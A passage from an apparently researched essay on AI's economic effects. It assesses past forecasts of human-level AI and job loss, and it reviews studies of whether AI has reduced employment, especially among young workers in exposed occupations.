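Belief in AGI may still explain why companies accept such a large risk, since even a small chance of building it first would be worth a great deal. But shareholders seem less willing to wait. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and its shares fell about 7% after its October results. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost almost 13% in a day, partly because its search business had slowed. If investors cared only about AGI, a slow quarter for search advertising would hardly have mattered.

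### Short-lived chips, crowded-out research and misplaced losses

The comparison with fibre may overstate the lasting value of spending on AI. Cable from the 1990s can carry data for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, and newer chips make the old ones uneconomic. If demand took five years to recover from a crash, the chips would be near the end of their useful life, while the cable could be used for many more years.

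In Caballero's model, capital that wears out faster must earn more each year to be worth keeping. If it wears out fast enough, the richer economy can't last, however optimistic people are. Buildings and power lines would survive a crash, and so would the AI models and what engineers have learned from them. The chips do have one advantage over the fibre-optic cable, most of which lay idle, because a chip in a data centre that can't keep up with demand starts earning as soon as somebody switches it on.

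Another objection is that a boom takes money and people from other industries. Caballero's model supports this for the boom itself, because the rush to invest raises interest rates at first, making borrowing more expensive for a battery factory or a drug company. Wachter and Wachter report that US companies' investment in equipment would have fallen in late 2025 without AI. AI may have crowded out other investment, or other industries may have cut back for their own reasons.

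Top engineers are also leaving companies like Google and Uber to found start-ups, which Steve Jang, a venture investor quoted in Fortune (2025), calls a "good signal." This is good for AI start-ups, but it leaves fewer engineers to work on other technologies, such as batteries. A full account of the benefits of hype would subtract what these engineers would have built otherwise, which lists of productive bubbles rarely do.

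Exaggeration can also damage a field that deserved support. Brown and Michael note in *A Sociology of Expectations* that failed expectations have severely hurt the credibility of whole professions and industries. AI research has also gone through "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell after earlier expectations weren't met.

The losses don't necessarily fall on those who made the promises. Global Crossing's shareholders paid for cables that later served people with no stake in the company. In the start-up data, experienced investors seem to have profited from the boom while newcomers didn't. Anthropic was preparing in early November to raise around $100 billion from the stock market, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That would pass part of the risk from its early backers to the public.

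In Caballero's model, wealthy investors bear the losses, and workers eventually get higher wages, though a smaller share of total income. But the model assumes that workers own no shares and all keep their jobs. A tax adviser whose pension fund holds Amazon shares could lose part of her savings in a crash, and if her firm had already replaced her with software, she would miss out on the higher wages.

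## How earlier forecasts of human-level AI and job loss turned out

AI researchers have been forecasting human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Some forecasts are about what machines will be able to do, and others are about how that will affect jobs. The two kinds need to be judged separately, because forecasters have often got one right and the other badly wrong.

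### Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985, computers could run a payroll and play strong chess, but no machine could clean a hotel room or follow an ordinary conversation.

Simon didn't expect mass unemployment, though. He argued that people would keep whatever work they did best relative to machines, even if machines did everything better. Most people who wanted work in 1985 had it, but this hardly confirms his argument, since machines still couldn't do most jobs.

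The most famous failed forecast of human-level AI may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying this, according to Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*. His own book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) is a more reliable source, and in it he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, or by the 1990s. Disappointments like these contributed to the cuts in AI funding in the 1970s.

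The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known sceptic of the time. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that human skill depends on experience and a sense of what matters, which nobody can write down as rules. AI programs then consisted mostly of written rules, and he was right that this approach would stall.

He was much worse at predicting which tasks computers would remain unable to do. He thought digital computers could only partly handle chess and Go, and could not handle natural translation at all. The program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Translation software is now routine. Much of this progress came from systems that learn from examples, which fits his criticism of rules, but his claim was still wrong because it covered digital computers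 in general.

### Jobs at risk, and the radiologists

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Press accounts usually treat this as a forecast. Fortune (2024), for example, gives it as the share of jobs at risk by the mid-2030s. Frey and Osborne suggested a timescale of "perhaps a decade or two", but wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear.

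Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to help them judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. A statistical model then extended those judgements to 702 occupations, using nine features of the work, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. Their 47% figure is the share of US employment in occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 70%, such as tax preparers, at 99%.

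The figure measures how susceptible occupations are to automation, so no count of lost jobs could prove it right or wrong. It also depends heavily on the method. In a paper for the OECD, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers do within each occupation and estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 countries were highly automatable.

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists was much easier to check. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

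Ten years later, the number of radiologists has held steady or risen, according to the economist Torsten Slok, cited by Rogelberg (2026) in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

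Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable defence of his forecast of what software could do, since software now reads some kinds of scan very well, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, decide which scans to take and are responsible for the diagnosis. Specialist training takes years, so hospitals that had followed his advice in 2016 would have run short of radiologists in the early 2020s, when they needed more of them.

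### What researchers expected in 2016

Surveys are a fairer record of past forecasts than single quotations, which people can pick because they look foolish in hindsight. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For each milestone, the combined answers give a year by which the researchers saw a 50% chance of success.

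| Milestone | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Missed |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met by about 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck better than a human driver | 2027 | Not yet due; driverless trucks began hauling freight in Texas in 2025 |
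| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Mostly met in 2026 |

About half of such milestones should arrive earlier than a good forecaster predicts, so the essay and translation dates hold up well, but the mathematics dates do not. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. The researchers had expected this about 25 years later.

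The milestone for research mathematics also required AI to come up with the theorems itself. People chose the problems in most of the 2026 results, so a strict judge could call the milestone half met. But AI met the half most people would have thought harder, proving the theorems, more than thirty years before the expected date.

The forecast for folding laundry, by contrast, was too optimistic. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that seeing and handling objects, which people find easy, is much harder for machines than tasks people find difficult. The researchers surveyed in 2016 presumably knew this, but still expected a robot to fold shirts as well as shop staff 28 years before AI could match a gifted student at mathematics.

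### Why researchers gave both 2047 and 2116

Late in 2023 the same project surveyed 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports two forecasts from the survey that are very hard to reconcile. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

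An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore jobs that inherently need a human, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only feasibility, not adoption. The forecast dates should therefore be close together, but they were more than sixty years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

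The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard case in mind when they gave a date for all occupations. Similarly, a partner in a tax firm might say that software will do "every task" in ten years, but remember the client with the undeclared flat when asked about the adviser's job.

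Grace and colleagues suggest other explanations too. Some respondents may have counted physical work under occupations but not under tasks, or assumed, despite the instructions, that employers would have to adopt the machines. Also, only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The survey results don't show which of these explanations are right.

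Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance that this would happen within a set period, such as ten or twenty years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected them in 74.

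Quoting either 2047 or 2116 without the other is selective. The changes between surveys are more informative. From 2016 to 2022, the date for all tasks moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, it moved thirteen years closer, to 2047. Researchers seem to have been reacting to progress more than anticipating it.

### Outside forecasters

Professional and serious amateur forecasters have no AI company to promote. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

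These dates assume that the milestone will come this century. They would be later if they allowed for the chance that it won't. But the milestone is much stricter than anything an employer needs. A firm could replace its tax adviser with software that is average at tax, even if AI still did worse than the best people in some other profession. So a person could accept the 2047 date and still expect a great many office workers to lose their jobs in the 2030s.

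The panel's independence is valuable, but such panels have a poor record on AI. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The 2026 poll closed before that autumn's mathematical proofs. Skill at forecasting elections and wars apparently doesn't help much in predicting AI benchmarks, and nobody yet knows whether it helps in predicting AI's effect on jobs.

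### A scorecard for 2023 to 2026

The recent forecasts below have dates, which makes it possible to mark them.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers: 50% chance that AI can solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Late 2023 | 2050 | Met 24 years early |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed |
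| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic: AI matches Nobel winners in most disciplines | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman: systems that work out new insights will probably arrive | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Met |
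| Mustafa Suleyman: AI fully automates most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office professionals | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Peter McCrory: no noticeable rise in US unemployment because of AI | July 2026 | July 2027 | Not yet due |

Mathematicians and AI together proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. If AI must work alone, the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP could count instead, though that problem isn't on the prize list. The same proofs settle the forecast Altman made in "The Gentle Singularity".

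Amodei says his forecasts about code were right. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", but he didn't say whose code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets the forecast charitably, as applying only to his own company. It estimates that about seven months after the forecast, AI was writing about 50% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared software. A minority of teams had reached 90%.

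Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amodei was therefore wrong about the date but right that a very large change was about to happen at Anthropic.

His forecast was much less accurate for everyone else. DX, a company that measures software teams' productivity, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written in the first quarter of 2026, and the average was about 30%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI already assisted with nearly 30% of US code at the end of 2024. These similar figures don't show that AI's share stayed the same, because one comes from developers' guesses and the other from software that detects AI-written code on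 GitHub.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) gives a more favorable assessment of Amodei's forecast, guessing that AI may well have been writing 90% of all new lines of code by March 2026. That could be true if one counts every line AI produces, including scripts that people run once and discard, but most people who heard the forecast were probably thinking of code that ends up in software. Redwood Research makes the same distinction about Anthropic.

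The missed forecast shouldn't count heavily against Amodei. Redwood Research reads him as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which would leave a 35% chance of being wrong. His later comments are more damaging, because a forecaster who grades his own work generously will find it hard to learn from his mistakes. In an interview with Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He said that this applied to "many teams", "not uniformly", only after Benioff pressed him.

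Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is the next major one to come due. Redwood Research notes that in March 2025 the company told the US government it expected AI systems to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. There is an excellent case that AI has reached this level in mathematics. Biology and engineering need experiments, and Anthropic has only a few months left to show comparable results there.

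### What Altman, Suleyman and Amodei said in mid-2026

On 26 May 2026, Altman told the head of an Australian bank that OpenAI's forecasts had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its effects on society and the economy. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and said he was "delighted to be wrong about that." Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) has the fullest account of the conversation.

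Altman didn't fully withdraw the warning. In a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, he said he had spoken up because he saw a real risk, and that "it still may" come true. The June 2025 podcast interview that Rogelberg quotes was already fairly mild, though she presents his later remarks as a reversal. In that interview, he said that many jobs would go away and that people had always been good at finding new things to do.

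Altman's explanation for the error is weak. He had let an AI answer his messages, with a note saying it was Sam's AI, and concluded that people care about dealing with people. But people who write to the head of OpenAI presumably want him to answer, whereas few care who processes their insurance claim. He did offer a useful test when he said he would be "more concerned" if companies were still asking in a year whether AI had raised their productivity and revenue.

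In June, Suleyman said that people had misread his February forecast. He told The Verge that it was about tasks, "So that does not mean jobs" (*Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, 2026). The forecast did refer to tasks, but to a broader range than he described in June. In February he expected human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. His examples in June were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. He also said that one could quibble over whether automation would take a few years, a decade or twenty years.

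The February version of Suleyman's forecast is the one to check in 2027. It will have been wrong if software can draft emails and slides by August but most legal and accounting work still needs a professional, regardless of any change in the number of lawyers.

Amodei changed his tone twice. In early May he argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and get about ten times as much done. In the same conversation he warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, so the adjustment might go badly, as Lichtenberg reported. In June he was gloomier. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) says that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology", though the company can't say how much. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in an essay that he wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted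 governments and companies to have time to adapt.

McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, then published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. He didn't expect one within a year either, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so both could be right.

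Rogelberg connects the softer tone to both companies' preparations to sell shares to the public. A founder might well prefer not to frighten voters and regulators just before a share sale. But this doesn't fit well with Amodei's return to his warnings in June, when the sale was still ahead. A simpler explanation is that Altman had expected to see job losses by then and hadn't seen them.

### What a poor record proves

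If a forecaster's past warnings of human-level AI or job loss were wrong, their next warning carries little information. Their record doesn't justify concluding that neither will happen, as people who have heard many such warnings tend to do.

Suppose a partner in the tax firm thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will replace most of her staff within five years. Then a well-known forecaster announces that it will. Assume he would certainly say so if it were true. If he also says so nine times out of ten when it isn't true, his announcement should raise her estimate only to 11%. If he says so only one time in ten when it isn't true, her estimate should rise to 53%. His announcement shouldn't lower her estimate in either case. For that, she needs evidence about the work itself, such as returns that the software keeps getting wrong.

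The reason a forecast failed also matters. Simon's failed because machines couldn't do the work. That limitation has been disappearing, at least for work on a computer, so the failures of the 1960s are weak evidence about the 2030s. Altman's forecast about entry-level jobs failed even though AI advanced about as fast as he expected. This suggests that he misjudged how employers would respond, and better models won't necessarily correct that mistake.

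The record so far narrowly favors the gradual view. Forecasts about office-type abilities have mostly been about right or too slow, while the quick effects on jobs that some people expected have not yet appeared. The margin is narrow because the boldest dated forecasts about jobs haven't reached their target dates. Amodei's handling of his code forecast gives some support to the promotion view, but the overall pattern doesn't fit that view well, because if forecasts of AGI were mainly sales talk, abilities should keep falling short of them.

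The errors in forecasts about mathematics show the danger of dismissing every forecast as hype. In 2023 the surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to prove theorems fit for top journals in 22 years and to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in 27, but the proofs arrived in three. A reader who knew about Simon's and Minsky's overoptimistic predictions might sensibly have added a decade or two to both numbers, which would have made the forecasts less accurate.

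## Whether AI has reduced employment so far

In November 2026 US unemployment was 4%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and the government lowered its job counts for September and October by 78,000, according to Associated Press' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). Hourly pay had risen 3% in a year, less than inflation of nearly 4%, as an economist points out in Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026).

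Output per hour worked rose 2.4% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Labour's share of output, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

These labour market figures all move for many reasons besides AI. Someone who expects mass replacement could cite the lost jobs and labour's low share, and a sceptic could cite the unemployment rate.

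The monthly job count is too noisy to reveal a modest effect from AI. It swung from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), so November's loss of 6,000 is close to no change. The US also needs fewer new jobs than it used to, because baby boomers are retiring and the government has cut immigration. Some economists think unemployment would hold steady even if employers added almost no jobs. Firms also had reasons other than AI to hire less, such as the high interest rates and inflation that CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) mentions.

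The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out a graduate who goes back to university because no tax firm will take her as a trainee. In November, 178,000 people left the workforce. Still, an unemployment rate of 4% is far below the 10–20% that Dario Amodei warned of.

Productivity growth of 2.4% is close to the US average of 2.2% a year since 1947. If firms had replaced one worker in twenty with AI that year and produced as much as before, that alone would have raised output per hour by about 5%. The figure is therefore evidence against large-scale replacement, but it can't show how much of the growth came from AI. Labour's share of income had fallen a long way before ChatGPT, and anything that raises profits faster than pay will lower it.

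Figures for individual industries are slightly better evidence of AI's effect on jobs. In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* (Baker, 2026), the economist Dean Baker looks at the industries where AI should have the largest effect and calls its impact "still largely invisible". Professional, scientific and technical services, which include accountants, lawyers and many programmers, gained 103,600 jobs over the year, or 1%. Film lost 4.9% of its jobs and publishing 1.6%, but Baker notes that both industries have also become more concentrated. Insurance is the one large industry where he finds substantial job losses to AI plausible. It had lost jobs for 13 months in a row and was down 77,200, or 2.6%.

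### Comparing more and less exposed occupations

To isolate AI's effect, most researchers compare occupations. They sort them by exposure to AI and look at how employment changed in each group after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Suppose a city has two kinds of junior worker:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior tax preparers (more exposed) | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
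| Junior care workers (less exposed) | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

The number of tax preparers fell by 100. But if it would otherwise have grown as fast as the number of care workers, there would now be 1,100 tax preparers, so the estimated loss is 200 jobs, or 18%. Anything that affects both occupations equally, such as population growth, is not counted as part of the loss.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI. Suppose tax firms over-hired in 2021 and 2022, when business was booming and borrowing was cheap, and really needed only 850 juniors. With normal growth of 10%, they would have had 935 by 2026. AI would then account for only 35 of the 200 lost jobs, and the earlier over-hiring would account for the other 165.

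Interest rates could similarly distort the comparison. They began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. If higher rates reduced hiring more at tax firms than at care homes, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Remote work could also distort the comparison, since it is harder to train a beginner who isn't in the office, and many of the jobs people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with.

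Even if the two occupations were perfectly matched, comparing them wouldn't show what happened to total employment, which in the table is 2,000 in both years. Suppose that without AI each group would have stayed at 1,000, and that AI led 100 would-be tax preparers to become care workers instead. The method would estimate a loss of 200 jobs, although nobody was out of work. It would also miss any job losses if AI reduced hiring equally in both occupations.

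### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has done more than any other study to suggest that AI is already displacing people. It uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations mainly by how many of their tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time, and divides them into five groups.

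The study found no widespread displacement among workers as a whole. Employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the three least exposed. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (89% of its 2022 level rather than 110%). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

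The shortfall is large for young workers but small relative to the whole workforce. The exposed occupations had employed about 57% of young workers, so the missing jobs equal about 12% of all jobs held by people of that age in 2022. That age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would amount to less than 1.2% of total employment.

Almost all of this gap arose because employers hired fewer young people to replace those who left, although several large companies have cited AI when announcing layoffs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others.

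Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do, which separate requests to take over a task from requests for help with one. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where people mostly ask for help, it showed no such pattern, and workers over 40 did slightly better. This is what one would expect if AI replaces beginners' routine work and makes experienced people more useful, and interest rates are an unlikely cause.

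Base pay followed much the same trend in occupations exposed to AI as in others. An employer who needs fewer trainees could pay them less, but many firms have fixed starting salaries and would find it easier to hire fewer people. The payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, so pay may have changed in ways they don't record.

### Pandemic hiring, education and remote work

The gap is much smaller after accounting for education. The estimates below compare young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth. They use a slightly different sample of firms, those that ADP had covered since 2018.

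| The comparison allows for | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

With all three, the 95% margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the data are consistent with no effect.

It is unclear whether to adjust for education. Language models are best at the kind of knowledge people get from textbooks, so a high share of graduates may be part of what makes an occupation exposed. Adjusting for education would then remove some of AI's effect. On the other hand, the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as ends of a range. They also found a gap in occupations where fewer than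 30% of workers have degrees, which less well-prepared graduates can't easily explain.

The timing of the fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI makes it harder to blame on AI. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment had risen about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, because office staff could work through the pandemic and waiters couldn't. It then fell about 30 points by June 2026. The first 13 points of that fall came before ChatGPT and only reversed the earlier rise, while the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

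Pandemic over-hiring should have stopped mattering once that boom had unwound, so it is a poor explanation for the last 17 points. But the exposed occupations were falling behind by about five points a year before ChatGPT and at about the same rate afterwards, so if AI became the cause in late 2022, it did not visibly change the pace. A slower, older trend, such as firms losing interest in training beginners, would fit the data equally well.

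Researchers also disagree about how far remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that the link weakened considerably when they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and still found the link. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job postings, and had identified junior workers by a seniority label for each role instead of by age. Neither team can rule out that remote work and AI act together, since firms that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt AI later.

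### A smaller gap in national data

The sample of ADP customers has too many large firms, manufacturers and AI-exposed occupations to be representative of the US economy, and the main analysis leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. So it matters whether the gap also appears in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households.

Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the ADP sample, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points.

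The survey and the payroll data show similar gaps at banks, software companies and professional firms, 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young people growing much faster in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Some people who would have become junior analysts at a bank may have found office work in a hospital or a city government instead, which would be displacement from one industry without a large loss of young people's jobs overall.

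The survey also has problems. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 answers to account for immigration, and in the unweighted data the gap roughly doubles, to 4.7 points. Research by Tucker at the Census Bureau, using administrative records by age and industry, found a pattern in the same direction as ADP's. The direction is therefore fairly secure, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19% to the whole country.

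The headline number also calls for some caution because its definition has changed. In the first version of the study, in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasised a 13% decline after allowing for whatever else was happening at each firm. In the new version, they emphasise the simple shortfall, which was 15% for the same month. They explain the switch openly, and the simpler figure is easier to follow. But they also report that the estimates within firms, which would best exclude trouble at particular companies, were more sensitive to changes in how they processed the data.

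### Job postings and layoffs

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) looked at workers of all ages and found no statistically significant effect in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They compared about 85 groups of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. They used job postings collected by the company Lightcast up to February 2025, and the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, up to November 2025.

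To express their results in terms of AI use, the researchers estimated from each occupation's tasks what share of its workers would be using generative AI. They did not rely on actual use because a struggling firm may push its staff to use AI, which would make AI look like the cause of the firm's trouble. Where predicted use was 10 percentage points higher, job postings fell 2.7% more, but the margin of error for that difference runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of almost 3%.

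Hartley and colleagues found no effect on layoffs, but their study could have missed a fairly large one. In a normal month, about 110 of every 10,000 workers go from a job to unemployment. Where predicted AI use was 10 points higher, the estimate is 14 more, and the data can't rule out 37 more. Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears far exceed what has happened so far, and that their results exclude anything close to large-scale displacement. That is fair if it means a collapse in office employment, but 37 more would raise the risk of going from a job to unemployment by a third, which most workers would call a serious problem.

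One of their checks gave a very different result for job postings. When they replaced the task-based ratings with a measure from Anthropic that relies largely on how people use AI, a 10-point rise in predicted use was associated with a statistically significant 11% fall in postings. They distrust this measure for the same reason they avoided measuring actual use. Their concern is reasonable, but unlike ratings of what AI could do in theory, usage data also show which tasks it has taken on. They conclude that the lack of an effect holds with an alternative measure, which is true for layoffs but not for postings.

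### Junior hiring, Denmark and the missing office jobs

Other researchers compare employers or workers that use AI with those that don't. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job postings to make this comparison and found that fewer people were entering junior roles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this result consistent with their own. This approach examines AI use directly, but firms that adopt AI early differ from the rest. For example, an employer already trying to cut costs may both buy AI and stop hiring juniors.

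Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and employment, and found little effect from chatbots on either (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). Strict employment law is an unlikely explanation, because Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily by European standards. The result is still a poor guide to the effects of agents released after the study.

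The newest estimate of the total job shortfall comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that a former US commerce secretary co-founded. The report, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that the US has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report also attributes the shortfall to hires that employers never made.

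This is weaker evidence about AI's effect than it looks. Extrapolating from 2019 assumes that nothing else affected employment over the next seven years, but the report itself lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. White-collar employment also began falling less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it.

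The report's figures on job adverts are more useful because they compare industries where AI use is widespread with the broader economy. In those industries, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed. Anthropic has also found tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

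### Why the studies can disagree

Differences in what each study could detect explain much of the disagreement. If young people hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 19% shortfall in their employment lowers the occupation's total employment by only about 2%. A study of all ages with a margin of error of several percentage points would report no significant effect, even if a study of the same labour market found a large drop among young workers.

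A fall in hiring also barely shows up in layoff figures. Suppose a tax firm has ten juniors, and three of them leave or are promoted each year. Normally it hires three more. If it hires only one, it has eight juniors after a year and six after two, without dismissing anyone. Job postings are more likely to show the change, but a count of all adverts for accountants mixes trainee jobs with those for people with twenty years' experience.

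Payroll records are much larger and more precise than household surveys, so they are better for spotting a change among young workers. A household survey contains few 23-year-old insurance clerks, for example, and some of those clerks will describe their occupation differently from one month to the next. But household surveys cover the whole economy, including new firms and public employers, so they are better for judging whether those young workers found jobs elsewhere.

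Using a different measure of AI exposure changed the result for job postings from insignificant to large. In the payroll data, however, the gap for young workers appeared with the main measure, Anthropic's usage data and five other measures.

Hartley and colleagues and Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw different conclusions from the same research, by Hyman and colleagues, on claims for unemployment benefits in California. Hartley's team cites it as evidence of a limited effect on layoffs overall, while Brynjolfsson's team cites it for suggestive signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. Both could be true, since a rise among one group of graduates might barely change the total.

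### Possible effects the data would miss

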